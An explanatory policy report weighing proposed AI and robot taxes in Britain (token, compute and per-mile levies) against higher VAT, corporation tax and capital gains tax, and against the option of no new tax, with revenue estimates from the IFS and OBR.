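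Falling prices cause problems for both a flat tax and a percentage markup. If the price drops by 90% and use stays the same, a flat tax that began at 10% of the price doubles the cost of the AI, while a markup loses 90% of its revenue even though the government's loss of wage taxes is unchanged. A flat rate would need frequent revision, and a markup would keep its revenue only if use grew about as fast as prices fell.

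The rates also look too low to replace the lost revenue. If the £15,000 service from the earlier example consisted entirely of tokens at £4 per million, either version would raise £1,500. Recovering the roughly £6,200 of lost revenue would take a markup of 41%, or £1.66 per million tokens.

Firms would respond by writing shorter prompts and choosing terser models, which saves energy and does no harm. They might also run an open model on their own computers, so no supplier bills them for tokens. Irwin and colleagues consider this a core gap in their scheme. They also expect some suppliers to under-report, for instance by splitting the same text into fewer tokens or hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Their fallback is a "norm" charge based on average use for each type of model, though they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to set it.

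A percentage markup is less exposed to miscounting than a flat charge, because an invoice shows what the customer paid. It is also close to a tax on the supplier's revenue, the base that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* prefers. That paper treats a token as an internal accounting unit with no fixed value, and is favourable to a levy of around 3% on revenue from AI models. Britain already has a digital services tax of 2% on the UK revenues of some large technology businesses. Duncan-Jordan wants ministers to explore extending it to AI companies and raising the rate to the European average.

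In the July debate, Anneliese Dodds, another Labour MP, suggested that governments agree on a token tax through the OECD or the United Nations and bring it in only when AI's effect on employment passed a set threshold. The tax would then do no damage while jobs held up. To choose the threshold, governments would still have to decide which job losses are due to AI, but they would do this once for the whole economy rather than separately for each employer.

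### Ansell's paper for the IPPR

Ben Ansell proposes the most prominent British version of the token tax in a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) that is mostly about ageing. According to IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain's rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026), an older population accounts for almost 80% of the extra pressure on the public finances by 2075. The AI taxes are among the paper's longest-term proposals, and IPPR describes them as ideas to explore.

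IPPR's *Taxing times* describes the token tax as a way "to directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models". The tax would require consistent auditing of AI companies, so Ansell expects it to depend on international cooperation. The National reports from the paper that if Britain acted alone, law firms and banks using AI here could pay a tax that their foreign rivals did not. Ansell also doubts that Britain could easily get foreign suppliers to submit to continuous audits.

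His fallback is an "AI unearned rents tax". In economics, a rent is a return above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have built an AI system for a return of £8m a year and it earns them £30m, the rent is £22m. In principle a government can tax much of that £22m without stopping the investment, though it first has to work out that the investors needed only £8m.

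Ansell reserves this tax for an extreme scenario in which AI wealth is so concentrated that most people could not sustain their spending without a tax on capital. The tax would fall on the owners of AI rather than on each use of it. The paper's other idea for an AI economy is a progressive consumption tax, with higher rates for people who spend more, combined with a tax-free allowance or a basic income.

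Ansell supports the token tax more cautiously than the headlines suggested. For the next few years, he favours using existing taxes, including higher rates on capital gains.

### A compute tax

A compute tax would charge the company that trains or runs a model for the calculations its chips perform. These calculations are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the tax would be the number of operations multiplied by a rate.

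A compute tax is attractive mainly because computing happens on physical equipment. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold for training compute to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety controls, so regulators have a measure to start from. A compute tax could also apply to a firm that runs an open model on its own chips and is never billed for tokens. Irwin and colleagues accept that computing operations may be easier to audit than tokens, and would welcome combining a compute tax with a token tax.

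They prefer a tax on tokens because a compute tax falls when a model becomes more efficient. Suppose a supplier improves its software so that writing the code for a website takes half as many operations. The customer still gets 1,000 tokens of code and has no more need for a programmer than before, but the compute tax halves, while a flat token tax stays the same. This is a fair objection to a compute tax, but a flat token tax has a similar fault, since it can triple with no change in the work.

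A compute tax also gives suppliers a strong reason to move. A model running abroad can answer a question from Leeds, and National Law Review warns that providers might relocate their heaviest computing to places with lower taxes. Britain could then lose the data centres as well as the wage taxes. A tax on data centres' electricity, another option Progress mentions, would have much the same effect in Britain, where energy is already expensive. Ansell's paper also warns of problems in designing and collecting FLOP levies, according to City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers*. A compute tax is probably the direct tax that fits least well with the government's efforts to attract AI investment.

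### A tax on robots' services

Taxing the service a robot provides to a customer avoids having to examine how the robot works. The best-developed British example is a proposed levy on robotaxis. JawaPos' *Robotaxi Mulai Mengaspal, Inggris Didesak Pajaki Mobil Otonom untuk Hadapi Ancaman PHK* (2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, proposed the levy in September 2026, the month robotaxis began operating in London. Britain has about 417,000 taxi and private-hire drivers, and the think tank expects self-driving vehicles to eventually make most of those jobs unnecessary.

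The levy would be about 88p a mile. The think tank projects that it could raise up to £47bn a year by 2050, which implies about 53 billion miles a year at that rate. Fuel duty currently raises around £27bn a year and will shrink as drivers switch to electric cars.

A levy per mile has advantages over a levy per token. A mile has a standard definition, and a taxi company cannot avoid the levy by moving a London journey to Ireland. The tax would also discourage wasteful driving without passengers, which accounts for almost half the distance covered by Waymo's robotaxis in California. The think tank argues that the government should act now, before there are enough owners of self-driving cars to resist.

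However, the 88p figure is an estimate of what congestion costs society, not of the tax that a driver used to pay. A car with a human driver causes the same congestion, so the reasoning supports charging every car. Charging only driverless cars needs a further argument about jobs or political timing. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, objects that taxing one sector at this stage would punish some of the country's most promising innovators.

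The idea is also hard to extend beyond cars. Customer service and programming have no equivalent of the mile to tax, a problem implied by Realtid's question about why only cars should pay. The government could charge a higher rate of VAT on services that robots or AI systems perform, but because most businesses reclaim VAT, the tax would fall mainly on households.

### South Korea's 2017 change

In 2017, South Korea reduced the tax deduction that companies could claim for investing in automation, as CHC explains. Supporters and critics often cite it as the first country to tax robots, but it did not charge anyone for owning or using one.

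Suppose, for example, that a company spends £1m on automated machinery and can take 5% of the cost off its tax bill, saving £50,000. If the government cuts the relief to 3%, the saving falls to £30,000. The company then pays £20,000 more tax than before, but the government is still subsidising its machinery by £30,000.

South Korea's example therefore shows that a government can reduce a tax relief for automation, which is easy to administer because companies already have to claim it. It provides no evidence about how a token tax or an imputed salary would work. Britain could do the same, and Mitha listed withdrawing the relief for robots as one of four options in 2017. But a firm that rents AI by the month has bought no equipment, so it would be affected only if its supplier passed on a higher cost.

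### What the public thinks

YouGov found in May 2026 that 47% of people in Britain would support an AI tax and 20% would oppose it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election. Conservative voters were in favour by 38% to 27%, while Reform UK voters were almost evenly split, with 34% for and 31% against.

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) used a separate survey, carried out by Opinium in April. King's reports that 53% backed an "AI retraining tax" on companies. The same share supported government-guaranteed retraining, so some of the support may be for retraining rather than the tax.

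YouGov asked about a tax on work done by AI, which could describe nearly every design above. People who support the general idea might feel differently about a charge on their own chatbot subscription, or about £8.80 on a taxi ride.

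## The case for taxing profits, gains and spending instead of wages

A government that taxes profits, gains and spending does not need to count AI agents, tokens or robot miles, because it taxes the money however the work was done. A payroll company that replaces ten clerks with software reports a bigger profit on its usual tax return. Its owners declare bigger dividends or gains and spend some of the money. Britain already taxes all of these, so HMRC would not need to define AI, and firms would gain nothing by relabelling their software.

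AI spending is also a much smaller tax base than labour. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, estimates that Americans spend about $700bn a year on building and running AI models, while American employers spent $16tn on labour last year. A tax on AI spending would have to be very heavy to replace much of what the government collects from labour.

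American forecasts suggest that AI's fiscal effects depend heavily on how governments tax capital. The Yale Budget Lab projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216bn a year to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if income did not shift from labour to capital. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, which discusses another set of projections, concludes that how the government taxes capital matters more to the federal debt than whether it taxes AI.

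### Why spending comes before capital

Korinek and Lockwood work out the theory most fully. They start from the standard advice of tax economists, which is to tax earnings and spending but not the ordinary return on an investment (the minimum return that makes it worthwhile to investors). They then ask what changes as labour's share of income falls.

Taxing ordinary returns discourages saving, which is the reason to exempt them. Someone with £100 could spend it today or invest it at 5% a year and have £265 after 20 years. A 20% VAT reduces what the money buys by a sixth in both cases, so it doesn't favour either choice. A 40% tax on each year's return cuts the growth rate to 3% and leaves the saver with £181, about a third less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government could abolish the tax on ordinary returns, raise the same money by taxing spending and leave nobody worse off.

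A tax on spending also keeps raising money as wages shrink, because people still pay it when they spend an inheritance or the proceeds of a share sale. If its rate never changes, it has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on the wealth people already own. For a 20% VAT, the equivalent rate on both is 16.7%, because £20 of tax is a sixth of the £120 that a customer pays. An open levy could also tax existing wealth, but it would look like expropriation.

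The model also gives a formula for the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national income:

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of national income when labour's share is 60%, and 26% when it is 30%. The ceiling falls towards zero as labour's share does, though no government would want to tax wages heavily enough to reach it.

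The government would turn to taxes on capital when it can't push taxes on spending any higher. A very high VAT would encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves at home. Beyond that point, a modest tax on ordinary returns to capital can be worth the economic harm if wealth is very unequal. Taxing capital becomes the main tax only in a second and far more speculative stage, when AI systems hold most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce, leaving human spending too small a tax base. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital then equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

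Some of the assumptions behind this order fit displaced workers badly. Everyone in the model receives the same cash payment from the government, and without it a flat tax on spending would not redistribute. The result that nobody loses also depends on people keeping the same earning power and being able to borrow when they need to. A clerk who has just lost a job may meet neither condition. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that people who cannot borrow or save would pay for the switch without benefiting from it. The model also has no foreign countries, so companies cannot move their profits abroad.

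Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into their analysis. The Economist now describes him as "of Anthropic". Korinek and Lockwood's advice to exempt business use of AI suits AI companies, though it rests on a 1971 result in tax theory.

### Ordinary returns and monopoly rents

Korinek and Lockwood would heavily tax rents, the returns beyond what investors needed. They expect larger rents if a few companies dominate AI.

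In principle, a tax can separate rents from ordinary returns without anyone estimating the return investors require. Under a cash-flow tax, a company deducts the whole cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest on its debts. Suppose the rate is 25% and a company spends £100m on a data centre. It saves £25m in tax, so its stake is £75m. If the investment pays back £108m a year later, the company owes £27m and keeps £81m. That is 8% more than its stake, the same return as with no tax. If a monopoly lets it earn £150m instead, it owes £37.5m, so it pays an additional £10.5m in tax, a quarter of the extra £42m.

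To work this way, the tax must also pay companies back when investments fail, which is hard to arrange. A high return may also be a reward for risk. If nine in ten AI start-ups fail, the tenth must make a very large profit to make the whole group worth funding. A tax official who looked only at the survivor could mistake that profit for a rent.

British corporation tax already has half of this design. Companies can deduct the full cost of much new equipment in the year they buy it, and the government renewed its commitment to this "full expensing" in October, according to A&O Shearman's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). But companies can generally deduct interest as well, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that the combination can subsidise investment funded by debt.

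### RAND's options for the United States

*Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts*, published in August 2026 by the American think tank RAND, proposes a six-category framework for examining the US tax code. The framework is meant to identify which provisions worsen the loss of jobs and revenue, which would remain effective, and which reforms could help. The paper concludes that reform should target outcomes rather than specific technologies, which is the core of the case for neutral taxation.

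The paper has six reform options, and several of them respond to features of American tax that Britain doesn't share.

| RAND's option | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the employer's payroll tax | 7.65% of pay, up to a cap | 15% of pay above £5,000, with no cap |
| Raise the corporate tax rate as profit per worker rises | No such tax | No such tax |
| Tax long-term capital gains as income | Top rates of 20% on gains and 37% on wages | Top rates of 24% on gains and 45% on wages |
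| Introduce a VAT | No national VAT | VAT already at 20% |
| Reform the tax rules on inheritances | Death wipes out the tax on unrealised gains | The same |
| Explore a wealth tax | Would need a constitutional amendment | Parliament could pass one |

Taxing long-term gains as income would raise $100bn or more a year, according to RAND's brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), citing the same brief, reports that a VAT with a rebate for poorer households would raise $200bn to $300bn in 2018 dollars.

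The tax on profit per worker is the most original idea. In RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Carter Price gives the example of a company with 100 employees and a profit of $1m, or $10,000 per worker. If it adopts AI and keeps only ten employees, its profit per worker rises to $100,000 and it moves into a higher tax bracket, even though its total profit is the same.

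This avoids defining AI, but it isn't neutral, because it taxes profit at different rates. A property company with three staff would pay a high rate without having automated anything. An AI company could lower its rate by buying a cleaning contractor with thousands of employees, and a manufacturer that outsourced its cleaning would pay a higher rate.

RAND also suggests replacing the employer payroll tax with a tax on profits, which it says would roughly double the effective rate on business income. The swap would be even harder in Britain because employer NICs raise more than corporation tax. Corporation tax would have to raise well over twice its current revenue.

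### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper that called for "increasing reliance on capital-based revenues", such as higher taxes on corporate income and on capital gains at the top, according to Fortune (2026). The company wanted to combine these taxes with incentives for firms to keep and retrain their workers, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

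Most of these ideas are technology-neutral. The exceptions are the tax on automated labour and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", since someone would have to decide which returns AI had driven. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A company in OpenAI's position also has reason to prefer taxes on profit, because it would pay nothing in loss-making years, whereas a token tax would apply from its first sale. The argument for taxing capital does not depend on OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI's support is only weak evidence that the policy would be demanding for AI companies.

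### What changes to British taxes would raise

The best British estimates are for 2029-30 and come from the IFS (Institute for Fiscal Studies), an independent research institute, which published them before the autumn 2025 Budget. The table adds two rough calculations that use the OBR's latest forecasts and assume that nobody changes their behaviour.

| Change | Effect on revenue each year | Source |
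|---|---|---|
| Raise the main VAT rate by 1 point | +£9.9bn | IFS |
| Cut employer NICs by 1 point | about −£6.0bn | IFS estimate for a rise, reversed |
| Raise corporation tax by 1 point | about +£4.3bn | Calculated from OBR forecast |
| Tax capital gains at the top income tax rate | at most about +£22bn | Calculated from OBR forecast |
| End the forgiveness of capital gains at death | +£2.3bn | IFS |

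If job losses reduced revenue from income tax and NICs by 5%, or about £26bn, the government could replace the money by raising VAT from 20% to about 22.6%, or corporation tax from 25% to about 31%. Either rise is conceivable, but corporation tax would probably have to go above 31% because some companies would invest less or move profits abroad.

Political promises limit the choice of tax more than arithmetic does. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised not to raise VAT, National Insurance or the main rates of income tax, and the government has also committed to keeping corporation tax at 25%. These promises don't cover capital gains tax, but Amdor, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *UK Autumn Budget 2026* that the Budget left the tax's main rates unchanged.

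### VAT and employer NICs

Korinek and Lockwood's theory points towards a higher VAT, and the government could use the revenue to make hiring cheaper. On the IFS figures, raising VAT by 3 percentage points would pay for a cut in employer NICs from 15% to about 10%. The cost of the £35,000 employee in the earlier example would fall from £39,500 to £38,000, still far more than the £15,000 AI service. Like a small AI levy, the cut would change decisions only where employing someone and using AI cost nearly the same.

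Even that may be optimistic. The IFS reached its figure of £6.0bn by assuming that employers pass a rise on to staff as lower pay, which implies that they would pass on a cut as higher pay. The government would then get some of the money back in income tax, but employing someone would cost as much as before. If employers kept the saving instead, hiring would be cheaper, but the cut would cost the government more. Employer NICs raise almost £10bn for each percentage point on the rate, and corporation tax on the extra profits would recover only part of that.

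A bigger objection is that VAT takes money from people who have lost their wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) supports consumption taxes during the transition to advanced AI but calls them generally regressive. The IFS, however, finds VAT in Britain slightly progressive when measured against household spending rather than income, because poorer households spend a larger share of their money on items without VAT, such as most food.

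The IFS measure is probably better for most people, because their income goes up and down more than their spending does. It is less reassuring about someone living on redundancy money who may never earn as much again. Their income has collapsed, but they still pay VAT on most of what they buy apart from food.

The usual reply is to return some of the money to households. If VAT rose by 3 points, a household that spends £10,000 a year on standard-rated goods, before tax, would pay £300 more, and one that spends £40,000 would pay £1,200 more. A rebate of £300 per household would leave the first no worse off and the second paying £900 more. Britain has roughly 28 million households, so the rebate would cost about £8.4bn of the nearly £30bn raised. This answers the objection fairly well if future Chancellors keep paying the rebate. But it leaves only about £21bn, so the government could not also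 afford the full cut in employer NICs.

### Corporation tax

Corporation tax is the most natural way to tax a firm that profits by replacing staff, but it works well only if the profit stays in the firm and in Britain. In the earlier example, the firm kept its whole saving of £24,500 and the government lost £4,655. The corporation tax rate on that saving would have to be 44% to replace all the lost wage taxes.

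If the AI supplier instead has little competition and charges £35,000 for its service, the British firm saves only £4,500 and pays £1,125 more in corporation tax, so the government loses £9,655. Most of the gain goes to the supplier, which may book its profit abroad. RAND finds that monopoly pricing of AI raises corporate tax receipts in the United States. It could lower them in Britain, because many of the dominant suppliers are American.

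Where competition is strong, rival firms that buy the same software may all cut their prices until the extra profit disappears. The government then loses the full £10,780 of wage taxes and collects no additional corporation tax. Customers can spend what they save on other things, so VAT revenue holds up better than corporation tax. This is a good argument for not relying only on taxes on profits.

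To deal with profits booked abroad, Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the international minimum tax so that the most profitable companies pay a higher rate everywhere. Other governments would have to agree. The OBR expects Britain's higher surcharge on banks to lose far less to profit shifting than it raises, which is mildly encouraging. But a bank with British branches and borrowers is probably much less mobile than a software company.

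ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that higher taxes on capital income would weaken firms' incentive to invest. Full expensing prevents much of this effect on equipment spending, but it delays revenue. American pre-tax profits rose by about 30% in a year while corporate tax receipts fell by 15.6%, partly because a 2025 law allowed larger deductions for investment. The Treasury could wait years for corporation tax to replace lost wage taxes if firms were still building data centres.

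### Capital gains tax

The main argument for taxing capital gains like income is that the top rate is 24% on gains and 45% on income. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that capital is not undertaxed, because the US government taxes a company's profit and then taxes its shareholders. Britain does the same, so a fair comparison with the tax on income counts both taxes.

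Suppose a British company makes £100 of profit. It pays £25 in corporation tax and keeps £75, which adds £75 to the value of its shares. A shareholder who sells and pays CGT at 24% owes another £18, bringing the total tax to £43. If the company had spent the £100 on an employee in the top tax band, income tax and employer and employee NICs would have taken about £54. For a basic-rate taxpayer, the totals are much closer, at £38.50 on the profit and about £37 on the pay.

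The Cato argument is therefore about right for people on ordinary incomes in Britain, and wrong for the highest earners. It also shows that full alignment could go too far, because a CGT rate of 45% would bring the total tax on the company's profit to about £59, more than the tax on the pay. A rate of about 39% would make the two equal. However, a rise in an AI company's share price may reflect profits the company has not yet made or paid tax on, and some of those profits may never be taxable in Britain.

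The government would raise less than the £22bn in the table, because people choose when to sell and a higher rate gives them more reason to wait. An investor whose AI shares have risen from £1m to £10m would owe £2.16m if they sold at today's rate, and £4.05m if the rate were 45%. They can avoid either bill by keeping the shares until they die, since no CGT is then due on the gain, though inheritance tax may still apply.

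For this reason, the IFS wants to reform what CGT covers before bringing overall tax rates on different kinds of income closer together. Ending the forgiveness of CGT at death would remove the strongest reason never to sell shares. Some reforms would make the tax more generous. Australia, for example, is raising its tax on gains but adjusting the gains for inflation, so that investors are not taxed on increases that only kept up with prices.

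Lewis Silkin's *Wheely Dealy Healey* (2026) calls the Budget's new relief for company founders a "byzantine bolt-on" and notes that, to qualify, founders must have held 25% of the shares at some point and waited five years before selling. The relief cuts the tax rate to 10% on at most £10m of gains over a lifetime, so a founder who made £1bn from an AI company would save no more than £1.4m and still pay 24% on nearly all of the gain.

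## The case for no new AI tax now

Opponents of a new AI tax can accept that AI may one day reduce tax revenue from wages. They argue that Britain should wait until that revenue falls, because a tax introduced earlier would slow the growth that funds public services.

### Growth and adoption

When a firm becomes more productive, the government can collect more tax whether the gain goes to its staff, owners or customers. Across the economy, it collects roughly 40p of every pound of national income. If the £140bn of extra output that Reeves hoped for by 2035 is an annual figure, it would bring in about £56bn a year at that rate. This is about twice the £26bn that the government would lose if revenue from income tax and NICs fell by 5%. Even if the whole £140bn went to profits taxed at 25%, the government would collect £35bn. Opponents of an AI tax fear that it would reduce the gains in output.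 If it reduced them by a tenth, revenue from other taxes would be £5.6bn a year lower, though the £140bn is an upper estimate.

A low tax probably wouldn't do much damage. The firms that gave up AI would be those that gained least from it, such as one that pays £15,000 for software that saves it £16,000.

The best reply is that firms don't know in advance which uses of AI will be profitable. A company that drops a barely profitable trial may never discover a use that would have transformed its business. Reeves told the June summit that adoption was "where the biggest gains lie".

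Adoption matters more because Britain imports so much of its AI. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, complains that the economy depends on foreign companies for models, computing and services (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). If much of the profit from selling AI goes abroad, Britain gains largely from using it, and a tax on use would fall on those gains. CHC quotes Korinek and Lockwood, who compare taxing AI's robots, computers and data centres to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Their comparison supports exempting businesses' use of AI, but not consumers' use.

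The digital services tax offers some evidence on both points. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) acknowledges that some companies passed part of the cost on to customers. But between 2019 and 2024 the share of people using social media rose from 88% to 96%, and the share using online marketplaces rose from 81% to 90%. The Treasury accepts that this growth isn't conclusive evidence about the tax's effects. The rate is only 2%, and most people pay nothing to use social media. A 2% tax on AI would probably do little harm too, but it wouldn't replace much of the lost revenue.

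### Business groups and free-market institutes

Before the October Budget, techUK, which has more than 1,100 member companies, asked the government to "do no harm" and to commit to no additional business taxes for the rest of the parliament. In its polling, 56% of tech businesses said that conditions in Britain, including the tax burden, made it challenging to expand. techUK also asked for a tax credit or deduction for developing open-source AI.

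The CBI, Britain's largest business lobby, argued in *Back business to unlock investment and power prosperity* that new or increased taxes would mean less investment and fewer jobs. It wanted a temporary group of business representatives to speed up AI adoption. techUK's *UK industries unite to accelerate AI adoption* describes a coalition that techUK had formed in June for the same purpose, with bodies including Make UK, which represents manufacturers, and the accountants' institute ICAEW.

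These positions all predate the Telegraph story, and none mentions an AI tax. The CBI and techUK would very likely oppose one, but their arguments are about business taxes in general.

The CBI and techUK would rather make people cheaper to employ. The CBI wants employers to start paying NICs at £6,000 of pay instead of £5,000, which would save £150 a year on most employees. techUK wants employers to pay no NICs on staff under 25 until they earn more than £967 a week, which would save £4,500 a year on a young employee earning £35,000. techUK's change could affect some decisions about whether to hire a graduate or buy software. Both changes would reduce tax revenue from wages before AI had reduced it. techUK at least says its tax pledge should be funded by restraint in day-to-day spending, including on welfare and the "triple lock" that governs increases in the state pension.

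Free-market writers blame existing taxes for some of the automation that an AI tax would target. The Adam Smith Institute's Madsen Pirie says that the 2025 rise in employer NICs led firms to hire fewer people and invest in automation (*How taxes change behaviour*). Pirie gives no figures, but it is plausible that the rise had this effect.

### The Institute of Economic Affairs in 2018

The British free-market case against a robot tax predates ChatGPT. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Robot tax would damage UK investment* summarises a report by Len Shackleton, which the think tank published on 11 May 2018. Shackleton argued that robots could realistically replace people only in manufacturing, extraction, transport and energy, which employed about 15% of workers. He also argued that protecting those jobs would make it harder for growing firms to recruit, and that a country would lose investment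 if it taxed robots when others did not.

He also thought the tax would be hard to design. Officials would have to define a robot and decide whether to tax one that made surgery more accurate. He argued that in practice they would end up taxing the profits the robot generated, which would be another form of corporation tax.

The 15% figure is out of date. National Law Review lists drafting documents, writing code and answering customers among the tasks that AI now performs, and these are mostly office jobs. More revenue is therefore at risk than Shackleton assumed, but an AI tax would also raise costs across much more of the economy. His point about definitions still applies to a charge per agent or an imputed salary, though it is weaker against a token tax.

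If technology did cause unemployment, Shackleton proposed cutting employment taxes and regulation. That might save jobs, but it would reduce the government's largest source of revenue when that revenue was already shrinking.

### The argument from past technology

In March 2026, the Treasury cited history in its assurance that AI would not reduce jobs overall. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Sky News that big shocks such as the industrial revolution had changed the types of jobs people do without an overall loss. He said that if a company hires six or seven people instead of ten, the others can take up new opportunities, according to LBC's *Minister plays down job losses as Chancellor prepares to commit to AI*.

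When a machine makes something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to make those. In the mid-20th century the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a roughly steady labour share of income among the basic facts of economic growth. The share has slipped in many countries since then, but generations of new machines have not come close to eliminating it. As long as the share holds steady, pay and the tax on it grow with the economy.

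This is good evidence about the long run, but it is less reassuring over a single parliament, because British wages lagged behind output for decades during the early industrial revolution. Employment can also recover without tax revenue recovering. If an employee loses a £35,000 job and finds another at £25,000, their pay falls by 29%, but the taxes on their wages fall by 40%, from about £10,780 to £6,480.

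The argument would fail more completely if AI could also do the new jobs. People displaced by earlier machines moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Korinek and Lockwood consider the possibility of AI "capable of performing virtually all economically valuable work". People would then keep jobs where customers preferred a human, or where workers were willing to accept less than the AI cost. A shortage of chips or electricity might keep AI expensive for some time.

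But a worker matching the £15,000 service on price could ask for a salary of only about £13,700, because the employer would also have to pay NICs. That is well below the full-time minimum wage. Even if that salary were legal, the government would collect only about £1,600 in wage taxes.

AI could cause trouble without reaching that point. Even if new jobs eventually replaced the lost ones, as they have in the past, the government would face a long shortfall in tax revenue if AI removed jobs within a few years and the new ones took decades to appear.

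### Acting too early or too late

The AI Economics Institute says the range of plausible economic outcomes is wide and the evidence of AI's effects on firms or the whole economy is limited. By waiting, the Treasury can learn which outcome is happening before it commits to a tax. Waiting is worthwhile if it prevents mistakes that would do more harm than the loss of revenue in the meantime.

Suppose an unnecessary AI tax would cost Britain £3bn a year and last five years before a government repealed it, a total of £15bn. Suppose also that if wage-tax revenue collapsed, an AI tax would bring in a net £10bn a year but the Treasury would need three years to introduce it, so waiting would cost £30bn. With these figures, waiting is the better choice if the chance of a collapse is less than one in three.

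If officials had already prepared the tax and could introduce it within a year, waiting would cost only £10bn and would be the better choice at any probability below 60%. All the amounts are invented, but the example shows that preparing a tax makes it more sensible to delay introducing one.

A bad enough outcome could outweigh these arguments. AB magazine puts the tax shortfall at £266bn if half of all workers lost their jobs to AI. That estimate excludes the extra tax on profits, and losses of that size would be unlikely to happen all at once. A modest AI tax would also cover very little of the shortfall. The estimate therefore supports preparing several kinds of tax more than it supports introducing a small one now.

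Ansell (2026) complains in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, published on 25 November, that politicians are ignoring a looming fiscal crisis. His summer paper for IPPR provoked angry newspaper columns and letters about a small tax on working pensioners, while his ideas for replacing revenue lost to AI made few headlines. The Treasury's study suggests that "ignoring" is too strong, but if ministers wait for public pressure before choosing a design, they could easily start late.

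### How long a new tax takes

The digital services tax took two and a half to three and a half years to go from announcement to first payment. The table applies the same timetable to an AI tax announced in autumn 2027.

| Step | Digital services tax | AI tax on the same timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement in a Budget | Autumn 2018 | Autumn 2027 |
| First consultation | November 2018 to February 2019 | November 2027 to February 2028 |
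| Draft law | July 2019 | July 2028 |
| Tax begins to apply | April 2020 | April 2029 |
| First payments | 2021-22 | 2030-31 |

The UK government received 79 responses to its first consultation on the Digital Services Tax and held another on the draft law until September 2019. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022), companies paid £358m for the first year, with about 90% coming from five of them. Receipts reached £808m in 2024-25, only about 3% of the £26bn loss in the earlier example. A token tax could take longer to introduce because the government would also need a way to audit token counts.

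Ministers can raise existing taxes much faster than they can introduce a new one. The higher surcharge on bank profits takes effect in January 2027, about two months after the Budget that announced it. In an emergency, the Treasury could raise VAT or corporation tax while it finished designing an AI tax, so it doesn't need to have one in place years ahead.

The digital services tax also suggests that a tax can be hard to remove. The government introduced it as a temporary measure until countries agreed on new rules for taxing multinationals. The target date for those rules has slipped from 2023 to 2024 and then to 2027, according to the National Audit Office and Bloomberg Law's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *An updated look at the UK DST* (2026) criticises the Treasury's five-year review for not asking whether the original reasons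 for the tax still hold. The law firm advises multinationals, but the criticism is fair. Parliament could give an AI tax an expiry date, though a Chancellor who relied on the money would be tempted to extend the tax.

### Whether studying a tax deters investment

Supporters of preparation say that drafting a law in advance commits nobody to using it. Opponents can answer that investors react to a possible tax before it becomes law. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre has to consider taxes ten or fifteen years ahead, and a public study makes another tax seem possible.

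People do respond to taxes they expect, as the rush to sell assets before the autumn 2024 Budget showed. But selling an asset early is much easier than moving a business.

City AM's *UK tech* reported that technology companies including Revolut and ClearScore urged the Treasury in November 2025 not to impose an exit tax, and that executives warned the proposed measures could make them abandon plans to list in London. These warnings are more relevant because the government had not introduced the tax. But they came from people trying to stop it, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would have done.

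The advisory firm Teneo surveyed 100 investors about the October Budget. *Third of investors would pause UK investment if business taxes rise* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32 would consider halting investment in Britain if business taxes rose sharply. These answers apply only if a sharp rise takes place, and investors who would consider a halt may still decide against it.

Some businesses were hearing about AI taxes before the Telegraph story. National Law Review told firms in July that their efficiency gains were increasingly likely to lead to tax liabilities. Giles warned pension firms in *Will pension firms become subject to a robot tax?* that they could soon face a tax on their use of AI. The Treasury therefore can't remove firms' uncertainty about AI taxes by keeping its study quiet.

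The risk probably differs between investors and users. A firm that rents AI by the month can cancel if a tax arrives, so it has little reason to hold back now. A firm planning a data centre has more reason to hold back, because it can't move the building once it's built. If the Treasury is worried about deterring investment, it could rule out a compute tax early and keep studying the other options. It could also promise a minimum notice period before any AI tax began, although a long one would lose some of the speed that preparation is meant to provide.

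## How much revenue the UK would lose if wages shrank

If wages and salaries fell from 40% of GDP to 20%, the government would lose tax worth about 3.8% of GDP a year. At the economy's current size, that is roughly £120bn, more than corporation tax raises. The estimate comes from a scenario in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026), and some of its assumptions could easily turn out differently.

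### The OBR's scenario

The OBR compares two paths for the next half-century. In its baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40% of GDP and tax revenue at about 38%. In the other, AI removes many jobs or weakens workers' bargaining power, and the wage share halves between 2030-31 and 2075-76. GDP is the same in both, but tax revenue falls to under 35% of GDP in the second, nearly 4 percentage points below the baseline.

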